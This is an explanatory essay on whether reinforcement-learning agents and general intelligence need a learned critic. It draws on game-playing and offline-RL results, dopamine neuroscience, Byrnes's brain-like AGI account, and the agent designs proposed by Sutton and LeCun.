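With a single set of settings, DreamerV3 equalled or beat specialized methods across more than 150 tasks. As far as Hafner and colleagues knew, it was also the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a staged curriculum. Collecting one requires finding or making 12 items in sequence in a randomly generated world, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 found diamonds in all ten training runs within 100 million steps, or about 2,800 half-hour games. Hafner and colleagues had simplified the controls by providing single actions for crafting and making blocks break faster.

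Hafner and colleagues also ran PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow on the diamond task, and none of them found a diamond. All three have a learned value function, so having a critic was not enough. The obvious difference is that Hafner and colleagues' own agent has a world model. They also trained one version of it in which reward and value predictions did not shape the world model's representations, and another in which image reconstruction did not. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. Both versions kept the actor and critic, so the experiment did not test removing the critic. It suggests that an agent can learn most of what it knows about its surroundings by prediction, and use reward mainly to learn what to do there.

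DreamerV3 remains a standard reference. *DreamerNav*, a paper on indoor robot navigation, names it as one of two leading world-model approaches, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses it as a representative world-model approach. But DreamerV3 completes the diamond task only occasionally, possibly because its memory is too short, according to *TransDreamerV3* (2025).

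### Choosing by value alone

Deep Q-networks use Q-learning and so have no separate actor. Their own value estimates determine most of the experience they learn from.

This can work very well. R2D2, a later system that learns in the same way, had a median score of 1,921% on the 57 Atari games, where 100% is the score of a human tester. MuZero's median was 2,041%, and it used about half as many frames of experience. An Atari player chooses among a small number of joystick positions, so it can easily compare them all. Comparing actions is much harder for a robot that can apply any amount of force at each joint, which is partly why actor-critic methods are common in that kind of control.

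Schrittwieser and colleagues also built a version of MuZero without an actor. They replaced its policy and value outputs with one set of action values, trained it by Q-learning and removed the search. On the game Ms. Pac-Man, this version did as well as R2D2, but it learned much more slowly than MuZero and finished with a far lower score than MuZero did. Because the experiment changed the outputs, the training method and the search together, it doesn't isolate the effect of the actor. They suspected that this version did worse mainly because it lacked the search, which gives a stronger learning signal than Q-learning's estimates.

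Q-learning is still a useful baseline for game agents, but it has had little influence on language models. Yang and colleagues found in 2026 that value-based methods were still largely unexplored in language-model training.

### Evolution without a critic

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with no value function at any stage. Evolution strategies make many copies of a policy, add different random noise to each copy's weights and let each one play a whole episode. The weights then move towards the noise that went with high scores:

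$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the noise added to copy $i$, $\sigma$ is its scale, $F_i$ is the copy's total reward, $n$ is the number of copies and $\alpha$ is the step size. The method does not determine which action earned the reward. The copies generate all the data by playing, without a critic.

Salimans and colleagues compared evolution strategies with published scores for A3C, an actor-critic method. With roughly equal computation, evolution strategies did better on 23 Atari games and worse on 28. They used a billion frames per game, compared with 320 million for A3C, but each frame took less computation because they didn't train a critic or backpropagate gradients through the network. Scores on some games differed widely. Evolution strategies scored 9.5 on Breakout, where A3C scored 552, and 1.27 million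 on Atlantis, where A3C scored 772,000.

To match the final performance of Trust Region Policy Optimization, a policy-gradient method, evolution strategies needed about seven times as much experience on a simulated hopping robot and eight times as much on a walking one. On a swimming robot, they needed less than a third as much. Removing the critic was only one of several changes in these experiments, so the results do not show how much difference the critic alone makes.

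Wei and colleagues found that noise rose steeply with episode length in a critic-free method that assigns credit to individual actions. Salimans and colleagues argued that evolution strategies avoid this increase because they add noise once, to the weights, instead of at every step. A critic is therefore not the only way to limit noise in long episodes. But evolution strategies can need more updates when a problem has many independent dimensions to search, and they still have to wait for each episode to finish. Extra computers help a great deal when episodes are short. With 1,440 processor cores, Salimans and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes, down from 11 hours on one machine.

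### Learning from records of play

An agent can also learn from a record of past attempts without playing at all. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) treated this as a prediction problem much like language modelling. Each record lists the situation, the action and the total reward still to come at every step, and a transformer learns to predict the action from everything before it. To use the model, a person enters a high target for the total reward. A courier model trained this way and given a target of £200 would ride as couriers did on days when they went on to earn £200.

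Decision Transformer has no critic and does no bootstrapping, but much of its training data came from agents that used value functions. A deep Q-network generated the Atari data, and an actor-critic method generated most of the data in the standard robot-control datasets. On these control tasks, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning, a TD method designed for fixed datasets. On Atari, it did better than Conservative Q-Learning on two games, slightly worse on Pong and far worse on Qbert.

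Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler method, copying only the best 10% of the recorded experience. It averaged 56.7 on a set of control tasks, compared with 56.1 for Decision Transformer. When records are plentiful, most of the benefit may therefore come from knowing which attempts went well, which requires a reward but no critic. On Atari, where the researchers used only 1% of the available records, copying the best 10% did much worse than Decision Transformer.

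Chen and colleagues trained agents on a task that required picking up a key in one room, crossing an empty room and reaching a door in a third, with a reward only at the end. The training data was 10,000 attempts made of random actions, so no critic had helped produce it. Decision Transformer then succeeded 94.6% of the time and copying the successful attempts worked 95.1% of the time. Conservative Q-Learning succeeded only 13.3% of the time because its value estimates failed to carry the reward back across the empty room. This result counts against the view that critics are most useful when rewards are delayed. However, random actions succeeded 3.1% of the time, so the data contained about 300 successful attempts, and without any there would have been nothing to imitate.

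Chen and colleagues also had the model predict the return on this task. Its estimate of the chance of success changed as events unfolded, much as a critic's would, although it had learned only from completed attempts.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies trajectory stitching, which means combining the good parts of different trajectories, as "the central limitation" of Decision Transformer. Suppose one courier earns a lot in the morning and little in the afternoon, another does the reverse, and both pass the same corner at noon. Bootstrapping can combine the good halves, because a high value for the noon corner raises the value of the morning that led there. A model that copies whole days with high pay may never find the combination. Chen and colleagues did recover shortest paths from random walks on a small graph, so some stitching is possible. But QDT, a variant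 covered in the textbook, addresses the problem by using Q-learning to relabel the returns in the data, which reintroduces a value function.

Ruoss and colleagues used an even more explicit teacher. They took positions from 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, rate every legal move. They then trained transformers to predict either the value of a move, the value of a position or simply Stockfish's best move. None of the transformers learned from reward or searched ahead. In tournaments between small models, the relative Elo ratings were as follows:

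| What the model learned to predict | Equal number of games | Equal number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | +492 | +252 |
| Value of each position | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 0 | 0 |

Even with equal numbers of examples, the value-based players had a lead equivalent to winning about four games in five. This may reflect the information in the labels rather than an advantage of critics over actors. A best-move label doesn't show whether the second-best move was nearly as good or lost at once. Ruoss and colleagues suspected that training on the engine's preferences over all moves would close most of the gap. Both kinds of player also learned from Stockfish's evaluations, since Stockfish chose the best moves too.

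Ruoss and colleagues' largest model reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against human players on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. In the tournament with chess engines it was rated 2,299, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data. A network that does no explicit search can evidently learn much of what a search produces. But Ruoss and colleagues pointed out that the method needs a strong teacher and is unlikely to do much better than that teacher.

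### How far the results carry

When AlphaGo Zero appeared, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos doubted that its method would generalize widely, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). Go has fixed rules, while a driverless car must handle unpredictable pedestrians. MuZero and DreamerV3 have since addressed part of this objection by learning how their environments work. They did not have to learn what counts as success, because games supply a score. Research or running a company often has no agreed score, and a critic can only estimate the return from the rewards it is given.

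Most of these agents also learned one task at a time. DreamerV3 used the same settings for all 150 of its tasks but was trained separately on each, and Hafner and colleagues left a single world model for many domains to future work. Skills can be narrow even within a game. Ruoss and colleagues' smallest chess transformer was rated 2,054 in ordinary chess but 1,539 in a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. This weakness in the trained model is a poor guide to what the same learning method could do with broader experience.

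The value of human data also seems to depend on the game. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to copy expert Go moves. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. This result fits well with Sutton's distrust of human knowledge. In Minecraft, an earlier system called VPT first imitated recorded human play, then used reinforcement learning to reach diamonds with keyboard and mouse controls. Starting from human play helps more in Minecraft because a random player may never get near a diamond, whereas a random Go player still finishes games and learns who won.

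Simulated attempts are easy to repeat, which makes critics look less necessary, because a method such as evolution strategies can make up for wasted experience by playing more. But having many attempts also makes critics easier to train. AlphaGo Zero's critic learned from millions of games with clear results, while a critic that judged startups in their early stages would have far fewer results to learn from.

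## Whether the brain is an actor-critic system

Researchers who think general intelligence needs a critic often point to the brain, because people can learn useful judgements even from rare and delayed results, as experienced company founders do. They argue that people are generally intelligent and that the brain learns by something like actor-critic reinforcement learning with a world model. If both claims are true, at least one design of this kind can produce general intelligence.

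Almost everyone accepts the first premise. The second is a claim about what neurons do, and neuroscientists still disagree about it.

### Dopamine as an error signal

Some neurons in the midbrain release the chemical dopamine, much of it into the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex (the folded outer layer of the brain). *What is intelligence*, a book excerpt in The Transmitter, describes how Wolfram Schultz's group recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that saw a visual cue before they received a treat. Once the monkeys had learned that the cue predicted a treat, the neurons released extra dopamine at the cue and no longer at the treat. If no treat followed the cue, the neurons fired more slowly than their background rate.

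The TD error changes in the same way. Suppose a treat is worth 1, later rewards count in full, and the monkey cannot predict when the next cue will come.

| Event | Reward + new value − old value | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Treat, before learning | 1 + 0 − 0 = +1 | Burst |
| Cue, after learning | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | Burst |
| Treat, after learning | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | No change |
| No treat, after learning | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Drop |

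Peter Dayan and Read Montague noticed the match and published the idea with Schultz in 1997. In the standard mapping, the lower (ventral) part of the striatum is the critic, which learns values, and the upper (dorsal) part is the actor, which selects actions. Dopamine carries the TD error to both parts and changes the strength of their connections.

The match impressed people partly because computer scientists had defined the TD error before anyone compared it with these recordings. But the recordings show only that dopamine activity resembles a TD error, not how the brain would compute one or whether the animal uses it to learn values.

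### How a circuit could subtract

*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes work from Naoshige Uchida's group at Harvard. The group used optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. They let mice smell an odour and then, instead of giving them water, used light to activate dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. Over time, D1 medium spiny neurons, a type of striatal neuron, became more active when the mice smelled the odour, as they do when an odour predicts a real reward.

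The researchers then activated the D1 neurons directly. The dopamine neurons responded with a burst, followed by a delayed inhibition. If the D1 neurons' activity represents value, the burst reflects the current value and the delayed inhibition subtracts the value from a moment earlier, so the dopamine neurons signal roughly the difference between them. The balance between the burst and the inhibition may also affect how long an animal will wait for a reward, much as the discount $\gamma$ does in the formula.

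Dopamine neurons gave similar responses in mice that had received no training, which suggests that the wiring is in place before any learning. This work, posted as a preprint in October 2025, is probably the best recent evidence that the brain computes something like a TD error. Kauê Costa, a neuroscientist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham who was not involved, told Mesa that the researchers had measured changes in facial expression after the odour training, and that their case would be stronger if they showed stimulation changed what the mice chose. Uchida does not claim that all reward learning depends on TD errors, or even on dopamine.

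### From predictors to plans

Byrnes's series of posts *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* tries to describe the parts of the system that a dopamine circuit does not explain, such as how a person plans a holiday. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch, as a randomly initialized neural network does. In his account, the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of genetically specified circuits that supply the reward.

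He illustrates how the parts work together with someone who is downstairs and feels cold:

1. The cortex proposes a thought, such as going upstairs to put on a sweater. Byrnes treats the cortex as roughly the actor and the world model combined. What it has learned to predict limits which thoughts are possible, and past reward influences which of them comes up.
2. Learned assessors, mostly in the striatum, predict the consequences of the thought. One of them predicts how good it is overall, and this is the critic. Many others predict particular events in the body, such as a sweet taste or goosebumps.
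3. The innate circuits combine these predictions with signals about pain, hunger and temperature, and produce a final rating.
4. If the rating is good, the thought persists and controls the muscles. If it is bad, the thought disappears and the cortex proposes another.

During the thirty seconds on the stairs, nothing pleasant happens. The innate circuits have no evidence of a reward, so they bootstrap from the critic's guess, and the person keeps walking. Real rewards, such as the sweater's warmth once it is on, arrive only occasionally and can correct the guess.

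The innate circuits can also overrule the critic. Suppose an animal has learned that a certain cue comes before unpleasantly salty water, and it then becomes short of salt. Its critic still gives the cue a low value. But another assessor predicts the taste of salt, and the innate circuits treat that prediction as positive when the body needs salt. The animal can therefore want the salt before it has ever enjoyed it. A textbook critic would raise the cue's value only after the animal had experienced the new reward.

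Byrnes also answers a common objection, that TD learning is too slow to explain long-term planning. In a simple TD system, credit moves back one step per attempt. If the brain's steps lasted 0.3 seconds, a month would contain about ten million of them, so learning to plan a holiday a month ahead would take about ten million attempts. He replies that some thoughts last much longer than a step. The idea of getting lunch is active on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first bite, so the critic can learn to value the idea after a single lunch. In this explanation, the world model contributes as much to long-range planning as the critic does, because it supplies the lasting idea.

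He thinks the brain's critic predicts the next real reward, whenever that comes, rather than the sum of all future rewards, as the textbook critic does. A stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds doesn't seem twice as bad as one that hurts for twenty, as a sum would imply. He doubts that this difference matters much for intelligence.

Byrnes presents the account as his own view and remarks that "there is never a neuroscience consensus". He worked through the basic predictor circuit in his head but did not simulate it, and he has revised the anatomy several times since 2022. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* praises his "remarkable synthesis", but its author had proposed a similar idea in 2016, that evolution gave the brain many specialized cost functions, so the praise is not an independent test of the account.

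### Dopamine as a learning rate

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, argue that dopamine sets how much the brain learns from each experience, while some other signal sets the direction of learning. If so, dopamine may not carry a prediction error.

Researchers gave thirsty mice a half-second tone, then a one-second pause, then sweetened water. The water came regardless of what the mice did, but over 800 trials they learned to collect it faster, partly by licking before it arrived. A model that adjusted the policy directly, as REINFORCE does, fitted the behaviour of nine mice better than a comparable model that learned values.

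Mice with larger dopamine responses to the water at the start ended up slower at collecting it. The correlation between the size of the early response and the final collection time was 0.81. If dopamine were an error that drives learning, these mice should have learned more.

The researchers then roughly doubled the dopamine signal at the moment of reward. For five mice, they did this only on trials where the mouse had licked in anticipation, and for six others, only on trials where it had not. The first group ended up licking less in anticipation than the second, when they should have licked more if dopamine reinforces whatever the animal has just done.

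The learning-rate theory predicts this result. A mouse that has licked in advance is already close to its best possible time, so when it is surprised, it has usually done worse than it expected. A mouse that has not licked will more often do better than it expected. Extra dopamine on the licking trials therefore amplifies mostly negative corrections and discourages licking. Coddington and colleagues simulated several other roles for dopamine, including TD errors, and each predicted a change in the wrong direction for at least one group.

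In a repeat of the experiment on four new mice, with stronger and longer stimulation, the effect reversed. The mice licked more, so dopamine now behaved like a positive error. Researchers commonly use stimulation of about this strength, so some earlier experiments that seemed to confirm the error theory may instead have shown the effect of an unnaturally large dose of dopamine.

In this theory, the ventral striatum belongs to the actor rather than the critic. Learning still relies on comparing actual and expected performance, but the expectation comes from the policy network's own output. This is close to REINFORCE with a baseline. If the whole brain worked this way, the best-known example of general intelligence would have no separate critic.

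The experiment does not settle whether the brain uses a critic. The groups were small, and the water came one and a half seconds after the tone began. Critics should matter most when rewards are long delayed, so such a short task is a poor test for one. Coddington and colleagues also suggest that the brain may learn policies and values in parallel, and compare this to AlphaGo's two networks.

### Errors that are not about reward

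Other dopamine signals track surprises unrelated to value. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara et al., 2025), mice heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones and had to go left or right for a reward. Dopamine in the ventral striatum behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, at its back end, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and its level did not depend on the size of the reward.

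The researchers concluded that the tail receives an action prediction error, the difference between the action a mouse takes and how strongly that action was expected. If a mouse goes left after a low tone when the expected probability of going left is 0.3, the error is 0.7. Once going left is nearly certain, the error is close to 0. The recordings fit this idea, because the signal shrank as the mice learned the task and was smaller when a mouse repeated its last response to the same sound. It grew again in six trained mice when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise.

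This signal matters for learning. Nine mice whose dopamine supply to the tail of the striatum was destroyed before training learned more slowly than five controls and never performed as well. Artificially releasing dopamine there biased mice towards repeating a response to a sound, but releasing it in the ventral striatum had no significant effect in the same test.

An action prediction error strengthens any repeated action, good or bad. A courier who learned only this way would make a detour automatic just by taking it often. Greenstreet and colleagues found that the signal could not support reward-guided learning alone, but could stabilise a habit that reward learning had established. The brain may therefore have an actor that learns partly by imitating its own past behaviour. The critic is still needed in their account, though it contributes less to the actor's learning than the standard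 theory implies.

Dopamine may also help train the world model. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in two parts of the striatum while rats learned to predict cues that had no value. The signal correlated with errors in predicting those cues, and later with errors in predicting reward. Byrnes's account already has many predictors with separate teaching signals, so it can accommodate some of these findings. But if dopamine signals many kinds of prediction error, finding one is weaker evidence that the brain has a critic in particular.

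### Learning backwards from the reward

Vijay Namboodiri, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, rejects the more basic assumption that animals learn as a TD learner does, by predicting what reward will follow a cue. Jeong and colleagues published his theory, adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR), in 2022. In this theory, the animal looks back from a reward and works out which earlier events could have caused it. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that dopamine would then signal a causal association instead of a prediction error, and that the memory of possible causes would last longer when rewards were further apart.

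*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount mice learn from each pairing of a cue and a reward is proportional to the time between rewards. If one mouse gets a pairing every minute and another gets one every ten minutes, then after an hour the first has had 60 pairings and the second has had 6, but they would have learned about the same amount. A learner with a fixed step size should learn more from 60 pairings. A TD learner could copy the mice by adjusting its step size to the gaps between rewards, but ANCCR already predicts this result.

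Qian, Burrell, Uchida and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, found evidence on the other side. They taught mice to link a cue with a reward, then added extra rewards without that cue. The extra rewards weakened the link more when they came unannounced than when a different cue preceded them. If mice only look back from each reward, both kinds of extra reward should weaken the link, since the original cue preceded neither. If they look forward, unannounced rewards should weaken it more, because the mice come to expect a reward at any time and the cue becomes less informative.

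*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* offers another explanation, that mice might treat two cues that both precede rewards as the same kind of thing. An extra reward after the second cue would then still support the general link between cues and rewards, and so protect the first cue's association with reward. The objection is plausible, and experiments could test it by making the two cues harder to confuse. Namboodiri has also said that the Harvard circuit does not "totally rule out" ANCCR, because his theory involves a similar subtraction.

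All these theories describe animals that learn from reward. Byrnes distinguishes a broad sense of reinforcement learning, in which actions that turn out well become more likely, from the algorithms in current textbooks. He thinks the brain clearly does reinforcement learning in the broad sense but probably doesn't use those algorithms. So the brain is good evidence that learning from reward can be part of general intelligence, and reasonable evidence that predictions of reward help. It is much weaker evidence for a TD critic that is separate from the actor. Neuroscientists do not agree on where the two parts are, since the standard theory puts the actor in the dorsal striatum, Byrnes puts it mainly in the cortex, and Coddington and colleagues include the ventral striatum.

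### One design and a small genome

Byrnes's larger argument depends less on dopamine. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he points out that the instructions for building a brain must fit in the human genome, which is rather small, and that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet the same brain design, without modification, produced farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has an obvious connection with life on the African savannah. Evolution cannot have produced a separate program for each, so he concludes that the brain must have a fairly simple general learning algorithm at its core.

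Byrnes gives the example of a person with a new remote-controlled robot. An ordinary person who tries the controls improves quickly within a few hours, without anyone having to breed a new kind of human or start a research project. He expects a future AGI to acquire skills in the same way.

This argument does not show that the algorithm's power comes from having a critic. Most of the dopamine experiments were on mice, rats and monkeys, and Byrnes thinks that all mammals, and to a lesser extent all vertebrates, make decisions roughly as he describes. If a mouse has an actor and a critic but cannot do science, something else must explain why humans can.

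Byrnes calls the cortex "the secret sauce of human intelligence". He describes it as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and much of its learning consists of predicting the next sensory input. He places the critic in the striatum. So the part he credits with most of human intelligence is the part whose learning most resembles pretraining, at least in that both use prediction errors.

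He replies that prediction alone gives a system no reason to do one thing rather than another. He gives the example of MuZero, which would keep making random moves forever if its reward were always zero, however well it could model the game. He thinks people likewise need innate likes and dislikes to decide which thoughts are worth pursuing. This supports the need for some source of goals, but methods without a critic can also use reward, and a language model can pick up goal-directed behaviour from text.

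The other difficulty is that nobody knows what algorithm the cortex runs. Byrnes says there are dozens of theories of its layers and the simulations built on them are unimpressive toys. "Actor-critic with a world model" also describes MuZero and DreamerV3, which are not generally intelligent. Even if the brain belongs to this family, an engineer would still have to find an algorithm within it that produces general intelligence.

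Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AGI at human level and speed would need about one gaming graphics processor, even for training, which is a thousandth or less of the computing power that companies were using to train language models in 2022. If he is right, a brain-like design would have a great practical advantage. But the estimate depends on his views about which computations the brain performs, and is subject to the same uncertainty about the cortex. He answers the objection that somebody would already have found such a powerful method by saying that a proof can be simple in hindsight and still take a very long time to discover.

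### What people learn from other people

People with much the same brains as ours lived for most of our species' history without farming or writing, so a brain alone is not enough to produce science. In an exchange about Byrnes's essay, one critic argued that even the correct algorithm might do nothing interesting without a good training environment and other people to imitate. He said he knew of brilliant people with little schooling, but none who had grown up without human company.

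Byrnes agreed that a programmer would have to provide a suitable environment, and changed a sentence in the essay to allow for this, but he did not think providing one would be hard. He pointed to Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without ever being exposed to a grammatical language. This is strong evidence that people can invent grammar without copying it. However, the children had each other, and inventing a language is different from inventing physics. The human example is of many learners passing on their discoveries over thousands of years, so it gives little indication of what one such learner could achieve alone in a laboratory.

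Human brains created culture, as Byrnes emphasizes, and no more intelligent species had to supply it. A population of AGIs with the same kind of learning could presumably build a culture too, although the human precedent doesn't establish how long that would take.

He also denies that people imitate the way language models do. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that people copy others because they want to, and that this desire ultimately comes from reward. For example, you become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. In pretraining, a language model copies automatically.

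Byrnes thinks automatic copying would hold a person back. If Alice hears Bob say something foolish, she can usefully remember that Bob would say it without starting to say it herself. Another participant in the discussion replied that people do learn from imitation, often without noticing, and that it hardly matters whether this is called prediction or imitation so long as human data speeds up learning. That reply seems right about the practical question. Byrnes himself suggested a training environment with simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks, and free access to the internet, "especially YouTube". His brain-like AGI would also learn from human culture, but it would use reward to choose which parts to copy.

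## Proposed designs that make the critic a required part

Byrnes expects AGI to have a critic largely because he thinks the human brain has one. Sutton and LeCun have each designed an agent that includes a critic, and they justify the critic mainly by what an agent has to do. The case for their designs could therefore hold even if neuroscientists gave up the standard theory of dopamine.

### Sutton's common model

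In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, Sutton (2022) describes an agent whose four parts share a running summary of what the agent has seen and done, which he calls the subjective state. For an Atari player, this may be just the last four video frames and the latest action. Perception updates the summary at every step, without going back over the whole history. The reactive policy uses the summary to choose an action. The value function turns it into one number, the expected return. The transition model, a kind of world model, predicts what state would follow each possible action.

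In this design, the agent uses the value function to change its policy, not to choose actions. It does so both after real actions and during planning, when the value function rates the results of imagined actions. Stuck at a red light, the courier might imagine turning onto the market street on her left, predict a crowd and give that outcome a low rating. She would then be less likely to turn there, even if she had never tried it.

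Sutton included only parts that many disciplines already recognise. He left out one of his own favourite ideas, tasks that an agent sets for itself, because too few researchers accept it. He also says that few agents have all four parts fully developed. His survey is good evidence that researchers in many fields find value functions useful, but it does not show that an agent without one would fail. Some of the agreement is also loose. Sutton counts economists' utility functions as value functions, but he says they began as inputs describing consumers' preferences, which are different from forecasts that an agent has learned.

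In Sutton's research programme, *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, each policy has a value function, the critic, which the agent uses to learn that policy. Perception and one policy "can serve as a minimal agent" because together they turn observations into actions, so an agent that had finished learning could act without a critic.

Sutton thinks an agent should never stop learning, which gives him a reason to keep the critic. Such an agent has no natural stopping point where it can add up its reward and start again. A learner without a critic could divide its life into weeks, but then an action that led to reward a month later would get no credit for it. Continual learning therefore suits a critic well, though it does not strictly require one.

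Sutton's model gives weaker support to the claim that the critic must be a separate component. He says that some systems learn perception and policy together, but that the two functions can still generally be identified. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero's combined network has both an actor and a critic.

### OaK and the size of the world

In a 2026 lecture at MIT, Sutton said the world is too big for an agent of this kind to represent in full. According to The Tech (2026), the university's student newspaper, he argued that an agent has to discover its own abstractions as it runs, because engineers cannot supply them all in advance. He proposed OaK, short for options and knowledge. An option is a way of behaving plus a rule for when to stop, such as riding towards the river until you are across it. Knowledge is what the agent learns about the results of following its options.

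A talk announcement from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, lists five steps that an OaK agent would repeat. For the courier they might go like this:

1. She creates a new feature, something she can detect about her situation. Here it is whether she is across the river.
2. She sets herself the subproblem of getting across.
3. She learns to solve it, which gives her an option for crossing.
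4. She learns a transition model of the option. Crossing from the depot takes eight minutes and brings her out by the station.
5. She plans with that model and treats the whole crossing as a single step.

If a shift contains 300 turns but only 20 options, a plan for the day needs 20 predictions instead of 300, and credit for a good afternoon passes back through fewer steps to reach the morning's decisions. If OaK follows the Alberta Plan's rule that every policy has its own value function, an experienced agent would have many critics. One might estimate how close the courier is to crossing the river, whether or not crossing earns her anything.

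Every component of OaK keeps learning, and every weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns. An OaK courier could use small steps for the weights that store the street map and large steps for those that track today's traffic. This might reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* reports that Sutton sees today's systems' inability to learn continually as their main problem.

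OaK is an outline, and Sutton's talk mostly pointed to existing research on its parts. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a summary from Amii, the Alberta research institute that supports his work, lists learning how to generalize among the things AI needs. Sutton admitted to Patel that researchers have no good methods for this. A critic needs to generalize as much as an actor does, because it has to rate situations the agent has never met.

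### Goals and ground truth

Sutton's argument against language models in the 2025 interview is mostly about ground truth. He told Patel that prior knowledge has to be a first guess at some truth, and that pretraining contains no truth about which action is right. He therefore disputes the view, held by many researchers, that pretraining supplies prior knowledge that reward training can refine. Suppose the software courier predicts that a human would turn left. The archive can confirm that a human did turn left, but the prediction task does not score whether that was a good idea. Once there is a reward, the correct turn is the one that leads to more pay, and the courier can test any human advice against that reward.

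Patel replied that a language model can predict what will happen, since a person can ask it how a user will respond. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but said that it would not be surprised to be wrong, because the mistake would not change it. Patel then described a model that notices halfway through a maths problem that its approach is wrong, and starts again. This is a counterexample if "change" includes changes within one attempt. Sutton's point holds only for lasting changes, so it supports learning during use more than having a critic.

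Patel also asked about models that had performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which seem to have the goal of solving the problem. Sutton conceded that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He thought mathematics was a special case because it is mostly computation, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world responds to its actions. Reward supplies both the goal and the ground truth even without a critic, as it does in REINFORCE. Sutton's argument therefore supports learning from reward but has no bearing on whether an agent needs a value function.

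Sutton wants a value function because some rewards come after a long delay, as with the founder who waits ten years. But he does not think reward teaches an agent most of what it knows. When Patel doubted that reward carried enough information to teach a new employee about her clients and her company, Sutton replied that the transition model learns from everything the agent senses, and that reward is "a small, crucial part" of the model. He added that the employee has to learn these things on the job because the world is too large for anyone to teach her everything beforehand.

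According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues more broadly that developers should stop building AI on human knowledge and start building systems that act in the world and learn from feedback. Their argument supports learning from reward and continuing to learn, but a developer could follow it with a critic-free method wherever feedback came quickly enough.

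### A critic with little trial and error

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) also proposes a design with a critic, but LeCun wants to use as little reinforcement learning as possible. He begins by observing that an adolescent can learn to drive in about 20 hours. A self-driving system might need thousands of trials just to learn that taking a bend too fast ends badly. He thinks the adolescent already has a world model and can predict that the car would skid.

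LeCun's agent tries to keep down a number called energy, which measures its discomfort. This is reward with the sign reversed, and Sutton's paper points out that maximizing reward and minimizing cost are formally equivalent. The energy of a state $s$ has two parts:

$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)$$

$IC$ is the intrinsic cost, which the designer fixes in advance. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists damage to the agent and violations of built-in rules as examples. $TC$ is the trainable cost, or critic, which predicts future intrinsic cost. LeCun insists that learning must never change the intrinsic cost, because an agent whose basic drives could change might drift towards bad behaviour. Byrnes's account of the brain similarly separates innate circuits from a learned critic.

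When the agent needs to think before it acts, it goes through these steps:

1. Perception estimates the current state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module adds up the energy of those states.
5. The actor revises the sequence to lower the total, and repeats the process until it has a good plan.
6. The agent carries out the first action or two and then plans again.

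Suppose a delivery robot can plan only one step ahead. Riding through the park has an intrinsic cost of 1, but the critic predicts a further cost of 8 because the hill beyond the park will drain the battery. The main road has an intrinsic cost of 3, and the critic predicts a further 2. The robot takes the main road because its total is 5, compared with 9 for the park. If it had considered only the intrinsic cost, it would have gone through the park.

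In step 5, the actor can calculate how a small change to each action would alter the total, because every module is differentiable. An agent acting in the real world can't calculate this, so it would have to try many slightly different actions and compare the results. LeCun describes policy-gradient learning this way and calls it "slow and potentially dangerous".

To train the critic, the agent stores each state along with the time and the intrinsic cost. Later it retrieves an old state $s_\tau$ and the intrinsic cost from a time $\delta$ afterwards, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error

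$$\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \rVert^2$$

This simple version does not use bootstrapping. LeCun also mentions versions that predict a discounted sum of future costs and compares the training to that of A2C, a standard actor-critic method.

LeCun gives the critic two jobs, both of which save computation. It predicts distant consequences without running the world model for many steps, and it lets the agent concentrate on a subgoal. A robot with a perfect world model and unlimited time could simulate the whole journey and add up the intrinsic costs, so it would need neither the critic's forecasts nor subgoals. LeCun's design therefore supports the claim that a learned value function is needed when computation is limited, but not that one is needed in principle. His argument about drift supports separating the critic from the fixed drives, but not from the actor.

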